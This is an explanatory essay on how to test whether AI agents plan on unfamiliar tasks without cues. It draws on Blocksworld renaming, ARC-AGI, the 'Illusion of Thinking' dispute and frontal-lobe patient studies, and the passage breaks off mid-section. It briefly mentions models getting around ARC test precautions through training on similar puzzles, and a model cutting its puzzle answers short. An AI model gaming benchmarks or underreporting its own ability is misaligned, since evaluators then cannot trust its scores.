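# Testing whether AI agents can plan something new without cues

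## What it means to plan something new without a cue

An AI agent is an AI model that acts over many steps, each depending on the results of earlier ones. Companies use agents to write software and operate computers, and developers usually judge them by the share of set tasks they finish. Those scores should reflect planning, among other abilities. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a collection of planning tests for language models, defines planning in its most basic form as devising a course of actions that would take an agent from a starting situation to a desired one. But an agent can also finish a task without planning, because the task's wording or the available tools can trigger a routine learned in training. Some researchers therefore test agents on unfamiliar tasks with few or no cues. The idea has a precedent in neurology, where some people with frontal-lobe injuries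 manage everyday routines but struggle to organise new activity.

### A puzzle with blocks

Suppose a tester asks an agent to stack some blocks. The puzzle is Blocksworld, a standard exercise in planning research, and it consists of a table, a few blocks and one hand that can hold a single block. The hand has four moves:

- pick up a block from the table
- put the held block down on the table
- unstack a block from the block beneath it
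- stack the held block on another block

The hand must be empty before it can pick up or unstack anything, and it can lift only a clear block, meaning one with nothing on top. It can stack a block only on another clear block. Each problem has a start and a goal. Say that block C sits on block A, block B stands beside them, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six moves:

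1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put C down on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

The order of the moves matters. After the second move, the hand could put A onto B, which achieves half of the goal, but it would have to take A off again before it could put B onto C. Starting with B on C is no better, because A would be at the bottom of the pile. An agent that works through the consequences can rule out both mistakes before it moves a block.

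Now the tester uses obfuscation, which means replacing the meaningful names in a problem with arbitrary ones while leaving its logical structure unchanged. In Valmeekam and colleagues' version, "pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb", "unstack" becomes "feast" and "stack" becomes "overcome". The word list in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) also covers the facts: "province" stands for being clear, "harmony" for an empty hand, and a block that rests on another "craves" it. The plan above now begins with feasting C from A, succumbing C and attacking B. Valmeekam and colleagues point out that the two versions are identical for a conventional planning program.

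The logic can be written in a few lines. A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment. Each action has preconditions, which must all be in the state before the action is legal, and it removes some facts and adds others:

new state = (old state − removed facts) + added facts

Stacking B on C requires that the hand is holding B and that C is clear. The action removes both facts and adds that B is on C, that B is clear and that the hand is empty. A plan is a sequence of legal actions that ends in a state containing every fact in the goal. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) measures a problem's structural difficulty by the length of its shortest plan. The shortest plan for the tower has six actions in either vocabulary.

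The tester could also keep the ordinary words but not tell the agent the goal. The agent would see the blocks and have the four moves, and a light would come on when it reached the right arrangement. An agent that solved the first puzzle might fail both this one and the renamed one, but the two failures could have different causes.

### Routines, plans and the software around the model

The model moves the blocks through a harness, the software that passes it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026) write in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* that the harness determines what the model sees, which tools it may call and when a run may stop, and that it can have large effects on measured performance. A harness can also give help that nobody thinks of as part of the task. For instance, if it repeats the goal before every move, the agent has a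 cue at every step.

A cue is anything in the situation that points to what to do, such as an instruction, a hint, a reminder or a meaningful name. A task is familiar if the agent has seen its solution, or a similar one, in training or earlier in the session. For a novel task, the agent has no ready routine and must build a new sequence of actions.

In cue-triggered performance, an agent does the right thing because a cue calls up a learned routine. This resembles habit in animals, which *Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network* describes as action that the situation elicits regardless of the consequences. Deliberate planning means choosing a sequence of actions by working out where each would lead and comparing that with a goal.

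An observer often cannot tell whether an agent planned a correct answer or reached it another way. Animal researchers face the same problem, and Pereira, Godinho and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to address it in *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*. Their mice crossed a raised maze, built on a six-by-six grid, to reach whichever tower was lit. The start and the goal changed from trial to trial, so a memorised route was of little use, and the shortest path often meant moving away from the light. The light showed the mice where to go but not how to get there. Tests of AI agents need the same distinction, because a tester who removes "the cue" may have removed information about the goal, the method or both.

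### Removing familiarity and removing cues

A tester can make a task unfamiliar without removing its cues, and vice versa. In each row of this table, the task stays the same and only the cue differs.

| | Cue present | Cue absent |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar task | File the usual weekly report when the user asks for it | File the usual weekly report on Friday because the user asked on Monday, with no reminder |
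| Novel task | Play a newly invented game after reading its rules and its goal | Play a newly invented game with no instructions and no stated goal |

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) is a test much like the Friday report. Agents go through a simulated seven-day week, keeping up an ongoing activity while deciding whether any deferred task is due. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) makes both changes at once, with a set of new games whose players receive neither instructions nor an objective.

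A poor result on a new game without instructions is hard to interpret by itself, because the agent may be unable to plan in an unfamiliar setting, or it may plan well enough but never find out what the goal is. If the same agent plays well after reading the rules and the goal, the second explanation becomes much more likely. If it also misses the Friday report, its trouble with acting unprompted extends to work it can do well.

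Familiarity comes in degrees. Debnath and colleagues rename 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the action and fact names in the same Blocksworld problems, which makes the text less familiar without changing the shortest plans. Cues also vary in strength. A tester can state the goal and the method, state only the goal, or just give a hint. Even the date is a weak cue for the Friday report. Probably no situation is entirely free of cues, since anything an agent can perceive may favour one action over another.

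The renamed puzzle is hard to place in the table. Renaming removes some cues as well as familiarity, because a word like "stack" suggests what to do with a block, although the rules and the goal are still stated. Renaming may also remove less familiarity than it seems to. An agent that recognises Blocksworld despite the odd vocabulary can translate "attack" back into "pick up" and use a method it already knows, so the puzzle is not new to that agent.

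A third change is to remove memory. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the harness maintains an agent's short-term memory (the model's current input), its working memory (a scratchpad) and its long-term memory (a database). A tester can wipe the scratchpad without changing the task or the instructions. An agent that loses its notes on Wednesday will not file the report on Friday, even if the report is routine.

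A failure of memory and a failure to act unprompted can look the same, because in both cases no report arrives. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) separates the two, because retrieving the right information does not determine when to act on it. One way to tell them apart is to ask the agent on Friday evening, after the deadline, what the user wanted. If it answers correctly, the request was still in memory and the agent did not act on it in time. Asking before the deadline would give the agent a cue.

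### Why a lower score proves little by itself

People do worse on reworded puzzles, so an agent that does worse on the renamed puzzle than on the ordinary one was not necessarily relying on the words. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a pile of disks between pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Psychologists have retold it as a story about monsters that pass globes to each other, or that change the sizes of their globes, with the same underlying structure. *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991) reports that in earlier experiments people took up to 16 times as long to solve the hardest version as the original with disks and pegs.

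In their explanation, people spent most of the time exploring without getting closer to the goal, because the strange rules took up so much working memory that they could not plan even two moves ahead. Once they had learned the rules, they solved the puzzle quickly, at about the same speed in every version. They were able to plan, but the wording temporarily kept them from doing it. An agent's lower score on a renamed puzzle could likewise come from the effort of handling the rules rather than an inability to plan, although a language model's limits need not resemble those of human working memory.

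Gunzelmann and Blessing (2000), in *Why Are Some Problems Easy?*, gave people three versions of the Tower of Hanoi and found that working on one version made them faster at later ones. Only 2 of the 37 participants could accurately describe what the versions had in common. An agent that sees the named blocks first and the renamed blocks later in the same session may benefit in the same way, so experimenters need to control the order of the tests.

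The remedy for the general difficulty of new tasks is a comparison group that faces the same change. The differential effect is the extra loss that one agent or group suffers from a change, beyond the loss that the comparison group suffers. With invented numbers, suppose that an agent scores 90 out of 100 on the named puzzles and 50 on the renamed ones, while a group of people goes from 85 to 75:

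(90 − 50) − (85 − 75) = 40 − 10 = 30 points

The agent lost 40 points after the change, but the people also lost 10, so only the remaining 30 need an explanation specific to the agent. Statisticians call this pattern an interaction, which the glossary of McGraw Hill's *Research Methods in Psychology* defines as one variable having a different effect depending on the level of another.

The test needs scores on both the familiar and the new version of a task. Research on schizophrenia shows why the familiar version matters. *Windows to the soul* describes how patients do worse than healthy people on practically all tasks, so a low score on any one task cannot establish a specific fault. Similarly, if an agent scores 50 on both the renamed puzzles and the named ones, its low score on the renamed puzzles comes from weak planning rather than the new words.

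The agent's differential effect also depends on the comparison group. A conventional planning program performs just as well when the names change, so compared with it, the effect would be the full 40 points. People are a more informative comparison, but an imperfect one, because the named version of Blocksworld is very likely familiar to an agent from training, and most people have never seen it.

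### Ceilings and scales

A ceiling effect occurs when a test is so easy that scores pile up at the maximum. Agents often do very well on familiar tasks, so a ceiling effect could hide a difference between their losses and people's. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that skill could be measured on a scale with no upper limit, and that the agent's skill falls from 130 on the named puzzles to 90 on the renamed ones, while the people's falls from 95 to 85. The agent loses 40 and the people lose 10, so the true differential effect is 30. On a test with a maximum of 100, the agent's score would fall from 100 to 90, the same loss of 10 as the people's, and the measured differential effect would be zero.

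A ceiling on scores can also produce a false differential effect. If the maximum score is 100, and the agent's skill falls from 100 to 70 while the people's falls from 130 to 100, both have lost 30, but the test shows a loss only for the agent, which appears as a differential effect of 30. Testers can reduce this risk by adding blocks until nobody scores near the maximum on the named version.

Real data show signs of this distortion. The *Meta-analysis of Face Perception in Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders* compared patients' difficulty in judging emotion from faces with their difficulty in other face tasks. The two differed by 0.22 standard deviations in tasks well below the ceiling and by only 0.06 in tasks close to it, although the difference between those figures was not statistically significant.

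Ceilings are one case of a wider problem with scales. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give the example of a 100-kilometre drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 kilometres an hour saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 saves only about 14. Whether the two changes are equal depends on whether we measure speed or travel time. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, likewise warn that interactions can appear or disappear depending on how variables are scaled.

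The same is true of test scores. Suppose the people in the invented example had gone from 99 to 89 instead of from 85 to 75. The differential effect would still be 30 points. But the people's errors would have risen elevenfold, from 1 to 11, and the agent's fivefold, from 10 to 50, so the people would seem to have been affected more. The original numbers avoid this problem because the agent starts ahead of the people and ends behind them, and any rescaling that keeps the scores in order preserves that reversal.

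## Three views on whether separate tests are needed

Researchers disagree about whether such tests are worth running, and even a clean differential effect would not settle the question. Unfamiliar tasks with few cues take a lot of work to build, and ordinary benchmarks already exist. Some researchers argue that only separate tests can show whether an agent plans. Others think only an agent's results on realistic work matter, however it gets them. A third group distrusts low scores on unfamiliar tests, because the format may have kept the agent from showing what it can do.

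### The case for separate tests

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes having a skill from being able to acquire new skills efficiently. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but its builders had learned little beyond how to make a machine for chess and similar board games. In the 1970s, many people had thought that a machine would need the full range of human reasoning to play chess well. A strong human player must have a general ability to learn, which would serve for other things too, because everyone has to learn chess. Deep Blue didn't need that ability because its engineers gave it the skill directly.

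Chollet says developers can "buy" skill by building in knowledge or adding training data. In an extreme case, a table could store millions of situations from a video game with the right action for each, and treat any new situation like the nearest stored one. With enough data, the table could play the game very well, but it would be no better at anything else. OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play, beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found, within days, reliable ways to win.

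Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. A test of intelligence must therefore control for prior knowledge and experience, and its tasks must be new to both the system and its developers. Even a wide range of tasks is not enough if the developers know them in advance.

This is hard to achieve, even for tests that Chollet helped to design. The first two versions of ARC-AGI consist of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule, and the solver applies the rule to a new grid. Each puzzle is different, and the official test puzzles are secret, but the ARC Prize Foundation believes that the latest models have got around these precautions, whether or not their developers intended it. A developer can have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, then check the solutions and train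 the model on the reasoning that worked. The foundation cites a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was given only grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model translated the numbers into colours using ARC's own colour code. Its training data evidently included such puzzles, but the run does not show how much its score depended on that.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, applies a similar argument to planning. His *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) describes what language models do as approximate retrieval. A model builds its answer word by word from patterns in its training text, so it can produce new text without having worked out where each step would lead. Planning requires knowing the possible actions and assembling them into a sequence in which no step spoils another. Models are good at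 supplying the knowledge. A model's wedding plan can look excellent because nobody executes it exactly as written, so conflicts between its steps stay hidden. In Blocksworld, such conflicts show up at once, for example when block A is placed on block B too early.

Kambhampati compares the problem to the interview question "Why are manhole covers round?" The first candidates to hear it may have had to think, but a good answer now mostly shows that the candidate has practised interview questions. Obfuscation, which renames the terms in a problem, is meant to make such preparation less useful. GPT-4 solved about 30 per cent of ordinary Blocksworld problems and did far worse on renamed ones. We can't infer much about current agents from such old results, but the argument that success may reflect preparation does not depend on them.

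An agent can also succeed for the wrong reason without having memorised anything. *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?* describes a system that identified skin cancers in photographs partly by looking for a ruler, a cue that the testers had left in by accident. Photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include a ruler.

Neither Chollet nor Kambhampati sets out the inference in full, but it can be reconstructed as follows:

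1. An agent succeeds at a familiar task.
2. If it had planned its actions, it would probably have succeeded.
3. If it had followed a learned routine, it would have been just as likely to succeed.
4. The success is therefore no reason to favour one explanation over the other.
5. On a task for which the agent has no routine, planning would make success much more likely, so a tester who wants to know whether the agent plans should use such a task.

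Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that an agent plans or that it only follows routines, and that either kind of agent would succeed at a familiar task 95 per cent of the time. After a success, the odds are still even. Now suppose that on a novel task a planner would succeed 80 per cent of the time and a routine-follower 10 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent plans after a success is

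0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 89 per cent

and after a failure it is

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 18 per cent.

The argument depends on the accuracy of these estimates. Step 3 may be false for long and varied tasks, where a routine might not get very far. Step 5 assumes that luck and persistence are not enough, which test designers cannot take for granted. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that random search could beat some early games in that series.

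### The case for realistic work

The case for relying on realistic work combines arguments from several authors, none of whom makes the whole case. Some of them want separate tests.

One argument starts from the definition of intelligence. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed some 70 definitions into one, which Chollet quotes: an agent's ability to achieve goals in many different environments. This definition does not cover how the agent achieves them. Chollet also accepts that performance on a task is the right measure when that task is all we want from the system. For example, a company that only wants its software repaired can count the repairs.

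Realistic work also contains novelty, which is a reasonable objection to step 3 but does not refute it. An agent that spends a day on a fault in a company's private code will keep getting results that nobody has seen before. If the job has ten points where either of two things can happen, it can unfold in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and the agent is unlikely to have learned a separate routine for each. But twenty small routines, one for each outcome at each point, would cover all 1,024 cases without looking ahead. The agent has to look ahead only where a move that seems good now causes trouble later, and a finished repair does not show how many such moves there were.

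There is some evidence that agents can do new things in realistic settings. The ARC Prize Foundation itself mentions an AI system that found a new result in quantum physics in 2025. The foundation thinks such successes depend on models that already contain extensive knowledge of the field and on exact feedback about whether an answer is correct. Someone who wants more results in physics may reply that physicists also rely on both.

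People who use agents give them cues such as instructions, documentation and a harness, so a test without cues puts agents in a situation that users try to avoid. The foundation keeps such help out of its official scores but accepts that better harnesses have economic value. It also expects the most general ideas from harnesses to end up inside the models, as happened with prompting a model to reason step by step. If so, help that now counts as external may soon become part of the agent. Kambhampati recommends permanent help from a separate program, which checks each plan the model proposes and sends back the errors until the plan is correct. Users of such a system would get reliable plans even if the model could not plan alone.

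The same reasoning applies to risk. An agent that breaks into a computer network does the same damage whether it planned the attack or followed detailed instructions. A safety test that withheld the instructions would underestimate the danger from anyone able to write them.

Defenders of realistic work can also complain that critics keep changing the standard. Chollet quotes the writer Pamela McCorduck, who observed that whenever a computer did something new, critics denied that it was thinking. Chollet thinks the critics were right, because the intelligence belonged to the people who wrote the program. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that definitions based on performance may be so loose that existing systems already satisfy them, while a definition like Chollet's may be so tight that its tests measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle.

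Realistic work is a reliable test of an agent only if its future work resembles the test. Chollet accepts task performance as a measure only if nobody expects the system to handle situations its creators did not plan for, and many users do expect that of an agent. OpenAI Five's record against champions did not predict how it would perform against the public. Testers could add changes to a realistic task that the agent's creators did not plan for, but the result would be very close to a separate test.

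### The case against trusting low scores

A low score can also mislead. Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when asked to use that knowledge. An English speaker who accidentally says "swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim", so a test that counted such slips as ignorance would underestimate the speaker.

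Psychologists have long had to allow for the possibility that a subject fails a task for reasons other than lacking the ability being tested. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. When researchers showed them objects that either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air, the babies looked longer at the floating ones, which suggests they were surprised. A test that avoids a physical limitation can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

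Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer, and gives an experiment for each:

- **Give machines human limits.** Tiny changes to a photograph can make an image classifier mistake a cat for a dog, although people see no difference. When researchers made the classifiers view images through a model of the human retina, the changes needed to fool them also made the cat look like a dog to people who saw it briefly.
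- **Give people machine limits.** Some classifiers label meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. People who had to choose from the classifier's own list of labels tended to pick the same ones.
- **Adapt the task to each.** People recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks past a certain point, when they suddenly fail. Classifiers seemed to decline gradually, but researchers had chosen the patches to suit people. With patches chosen to suit the classifiers, they failed suddenly too.

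All three experiments concern vision, but the same point applies to agents. An agent that receives a game as a grid of numbers may fail because it cannot make out the objects. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) attributes ARC-AGI-3 results to perception rather than planning, and reports that an agent with a custom harness cleared 143 of the 183 public levels. Comparisons between machines and people can also go wrong by overestimating what people can do. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner (2019) warns against this bias, which he calls "anthropofabulation".

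The invented example assumed that a planner would fail the novel task only 20 per cent of the time, so a failure cut the probability that the agent plans from 50 to 18 per cent. If the format were so awkward that a planner would fail 90 per cent of the time and a routine-follower 99 per cent, the tester would learn almost nothing from a failure, because the probability would fall only to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.99), or about 48 per cent.

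This argument is risky because anyone can use it to blame the test format for any failure. Firestone proposes removing the supposed obstacle and testing again. In one study, nine image classifiers stayed close to chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. Poor vision could not explain this, the labels were the same for people and machines, and ducklings and insects can manage similar tasks. On one of the problems, people needed six examples, while the best classifier was not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone concludes that those classifiers lacked the underlying ability.

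### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, researchers at Apple started an argument about whether separate tests are needed. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave language models four puzzles whose size could be increased one step at a time. Two were Blocksworld and the Tower of Hanoi. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a single row have to change sides. In River Crossing, actors and their talent agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

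Most of the tests compared reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, with ordinary versions of the same models. Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 attempts at each puzzle size and allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet up to 64,000 tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. The ordinary models did as well or better on small puzzles, while the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to around zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less working, although they were well below their token limit. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve planning problems.

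Lawsen (2025) replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, and blamed the design of the tests. The Tower of Hanoi with N disks takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, because the player has to move the smaller disks out of the way, move the largest one and then put the others back on top. At about 10 tokens a move, the 8,191 moves for 13 disks would need some 82,000 tokens, which is over the models' output limit. But the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and eight disks need only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that the models cut their answers short anyway. One wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

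In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks but defended the main result. With eight disks, the first illegal or wrong move typically came around move 40. A model that simply stopped listing moves early would leave a correct but unfinished list, so these errors are a good answer to Lawsen's suggestion.

Occasional random slips do not seem to explain the collapse either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. If it succeeded 97 per cent of the time and was equally likely to slip at every move, it should solve the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, about 78 per cent of the time (0.97^(255/31)). It did much worse, so each move must have become harder as the number of disks grew.

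Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the effect of answer length directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still had trouble at around eight disks. When two copies of the model worked on the puzzle together, they began to struggle at four disks, and often made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the solution.

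Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was much stronger. With six or more pairs and a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution, yet Shojaee and colleagues had counted every attempt at it as a failure. They later removed those cases, but pointed out that their models mostly failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and suggested that examples of the puzzle might be rare on the web. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with the solvable puzzles for a two-person boat, which have at most three pairs, so even in 2025 not all reasoning models failed at this size.

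Gemini also solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but the length of a solution is a poor guide to how much planning it takes. This solution's 197 crossings repeat a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair rows back, until everyone is over. The routine does not work with a boat for three, and Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that the hardest puzzles were those with four or five pairs and a boat that size.

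Lawsen also asked the models to write a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, so that they did not have to write out thousands of moves themselves. Several did this with very high accuracy, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. These models could therefore produce the method. With this format, however, they may have retrieved it rather than worked it out, because standard programs for the Tower of Hanoi are probably in their training data, as Shojaee and colleagues say in explaining why they did not allow tools.

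Another of Apple's experiments undermines the idea that the collapse was a failure of planning. Shojaee and colleagues gave the models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, so they only had to carry it out, and the models still failed at about the same size as before. The same happened with Checker Jumping. This weakness would matter in any long job. But because the models failed at about the same point when given the algorithm, their failure without it is weak evidence that they could not devise one.

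### Questions of fact

If the patients with frontal-lobe injuries fail only at new activity, then success at familiar tasks does not require intact planning, at least in people. If they fail at anything sufficiently difficult, new or not, they are a much weaker model for tests of AI agents.

The views also lead to different predictions about how current agents will perform when testers remove the familiar words or the instructions. If Kambhampati is right, agents should do much worse on renamed puzzles, by more than the harder text can explain. If Firestone's concern is right, much of that loss should disappear when testers fix the format without restoring the cue.

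An agent may be able to score highly on a novel task without planning, so the score alone may not show how it did so. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) show in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* how human bias can distort judgements about mechanism. Their experiments indicated that machines might not need feedback mechanisms for certain visual reasoning tasks, although earlier researchers had suggested they did. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) looks for evidence besides the score, such as whether an agent revises its approach when a game gives it new information.

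The case for relying on realistic work depends most on what the separate tests add. If ordinary benchmarks already predict the scores on novel tasks, there is little reason to run both. But suppose two agents do equally well on ordinary benchmarks, one does much worse on novel tasks, and only that one fails when its job changes. Then even an employer who does not care how agents work would want to see the scores on novel tasks.

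## Patients who manage routines but cannot organise new activity

Norman and Shallice (1980), in *Attention to Action*, proposed that people control their actions at two levels. The lower level runs familiar actions without deliberate attention. The upper level influences the lower one when no familiar action fits the situation. Someone whose brain injury damaged only the upper level should still manage routines but have trouble planning new activities.

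### How a routine starts

In this model, a schema is a learned program for an action. Large schemas contain smaller ones. When someone starts to drive, the driving schema activates schemas for steering, accelerating and stopping, and these activate still smaller ones, such as braking or changing gear.

A schema gets from memory to action in four steps:

1. A larger schema, or something in the surroundings, activates it.
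2. Its activation rises further if the surroundings match its trigger conditions, which specify when the action is appropriate.
3. It competes with other active schemas. Schemas that need the same hand or the same mental resource reduce each other's activation.
4. Once its activation passes a threshold, it takes control of the action. It keeps control until the action is complete or something blocks it, even if its activation falls in the meantime.

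Norman and Shallice call the competition "contention scheduling". In one of their examples, a skilled typist types the word "very". The "v" and the "r" both use the left index finger, so the schemas for those letters compete. The "y" uses the right index finger, which can start moving while the left hand is still busy.

The upper level, the supervisory system, can raise or lower a schema's activation, but it can't select an action directly, so a strong enough trigger can override it. Norman and Shallice use this to explain why people trying to concentrate on one thing get distracted by hearing their own name.

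The model has no equations, but its main influences amount to a sum:

activation = input from larger schemas + match with the surroundings + motivation + supervisory influence − inhibition from competing schemas

Suppose a woman has driven the same way to work for years, and today she has to turn off to see a dentist. The activation threshold for selecting an action is 10. At the junction, without supervision, the usual route has an activation of 12 and the turning only 6. The supervisory system adds 7 to the turning and takes 5 from the usual route, leaving them at 13 and 7, so she turns off. If her attention lapses at the junction, she will drive to work. Healthy people make mistakes like this. Norman and Shallice mention a man who went to his garage to drive to work and found that he had put on his gardening boots and jacket.

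They list five kinds of task that need the supervisory system:

- planning or making decisions
- putting something right when it goes wrong
- carrying out new or poorly learned sequences of actions
- doing something dangerous or technically difficult
- overcoming a strong habit or resisting temptation

Because novelty is only one item on the list, a patient who fails a new task may have failed for another reason.

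### What the model predicts after frontal damage

Norman and Shallice noticed that the supervisory system's functions were much like those the Russian neuropsychologist Alexander Luria had assigned to the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes. Damage there should leave contention scheduling to work alone. Patients should still manage routine tasks when the right trigger is present, but struggle with the five kinds of task on the list.

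The model also predicts two seemingly opposite errors. When one schema is much stronger than the rest, the patient should be unable to stop using it. Without supervision, the woman in the example would drive to work every time, because that schema wins by 12 to 6. When several schemas are about equally strong, small changes in the surroundings should determine which one takes control, so the patient should be easily distracted. Doctors had already seen both problems in frontal patients, some of whom kept sorting cards by an old rule after being told it was wrong. The model therefore explained known symptoms with one mechanism, but it still needed new tests.

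Some frontal patients are impaired even on routine tasks, so the prediction that routines survive is too simple. Shallice and Cipolotti review a series of reaction-time experiments in *Prefrontal cortex and neurological impairments of active thought*. In one task, healthy people took 607 milliseconds on average to respond, and three groups of frontal patients took between 533 and 643. A fourth group, with damage high up on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, took 821. These patients were slow even when they only had to respond to a signal. The researchers proposed that an active schema fades within seconds, so people do even a simple task better when higher-level control strengthens the schema. This explanation keeps the model consistent with the results, but it makes the line between routine and non-routine tasks less clear.

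### A new puzzle with a stated goal

In 1982 Shallice tested the idea that brain damage can impair non-routine tasks independently of routine ones. He used the Tower of London, a puzzle related to the Tower of Hanoi and designed with ideas from artificial intelligence to depend heavily on planning. The player moves coloured balls between pegs, one at a time, to reach a given arrangement in as few moves as possible.

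Some of the problems require a detour. Suppose there are three pegs in a row, with a red ball on top of a blue one on the middle peg. The goal is to have both balls on the left peg, again with red on top. If the player moves the red ball straight to the left peg, it ends up under the blue one. The solution is to move red to the right, blue to the left and then red to the left. The first move takes the red ball away from its goal, so the player has to look ahead to see why it helps. Putting A on B too early is a similar mistake in the block puzzle.

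The study had 61 patients. Those with damage towards the front of the left hemisphere had a specific deficit on the puzzle, but those with frontal damage on the right did not. Shallice's further investigations supported the view that the problem was planning.

Patients taking the Tower of London test still get most of the cues, even when the puzzle is new to them. They only have to work out the moves, because the tester explains the rules, shows the goal and says when to begin.

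Practice may also make a difference. Morris and colleagues (1997) tested 59 patients on the Tower of Hanoi. Those with left frontal damage had particular trouble with problems that required a detour and came fairly early in the session. Perhaps the detour had become more familiar by the later problems.

Patients can score well on such puzzles and still have serious trouble elsewhere. *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex* (Chau, Law and colleagues, 2025) discusses a patient whose damage was confined to the frontal pole, the very front of the brain. This patient performed normally on the Tower of London and several other tests meant to detect frontal damage.

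### Objects that trigger their own use

In 1983 the French neurologist François Lhermitte described patients with frontal lobe damage who used objects only because the objects were in front of them. A patient shown a pair of glasses might put them on. Lhermitte called this utilization behaviour. The actions were normal and suited the objects, but there was no reason to do them at that moment.

Ishihara and colleagues described a later patient, a 72-year-old man who had had a stroke in the left frontal lobe. When an examiner set out toothpaste and a toothbrush, the man brushed his teeth without being asked. When given a pen and paper, he started writing correct sentences. The only reason he could give for using the objects was that he had wanted to.

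Lhermitte's method was flawed because he put objects into patients' hands or encouraged them to take hold of them. A patient silently handed a pair of glasses may reasonably conclude that the doctor wants them put on. In 1989 Shallice, Burgess and two colleagues therefore separated two forms of the behaviour. In the induced form, the examiner prompts the patient by offering the object, as Lhermitte did. In the incidental form, the objects are simply within reach while the examiner has the patient do something else.

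Incidental utilization behaviour is much harder to explain as politeness, because a patient who deals from a pack of cards after being told to do another task is not following instructions. Shallice and Cipolotti see utilization behaviour as contention scheduling operating alone, so that the cards trigger the schema for dealing and nothing inhibits it.

In both procedures, the patients' actions were familiar and the objects still cued them. The 1989 study removed only the examiner's invitation. Utilization behaviour is good evidence that a cue can trigger an intact routine without a plan, but it does not show that the patient could not make a plan if one were needed.

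A cue can also prompt the wrong word. In the second part of the Hayling test, the examiner reads out a sentence with its last word missing, such as "The ship sank very close to the", and the patient must complete it with an unrelated word, such as "banana". Burgess and Shallice (1996) gave the test to 91 patients. Those with damage at the front of the brain had more than twice the error score of patients with damage further back or of healthy people.

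After a few sentences, healthy people tended to find an easier method than holding back the obvious word. They looked around the room and chose an object before they heard the next sentence, so they only had to check that the word didn't fit by accident. Patients with damage at the front of the brain rarely gave answers of this kind. The instructions didn't mention this method, so each person had to come up with it alone. The patients' difficulty, which at first looked like a failure to hold back the obvious word, may have been partly a failure to find a method.

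### Six small tasks and a shopping trip

Shallice and Burgess (1991), in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, tested three people with head injuries that involved the prefrontal cortex. All three did well on tests of perception, language and intelligence. They scored above 112 on both halves of a standard intelligence test, on which the average is 100, according to Chau and colleagues. Two also did well on various other tests for frontal damage.

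The researchers gave the patients two new tests, each made up of fairly simple tasks that they had to organise for themselves over 15 to 30 minutes.

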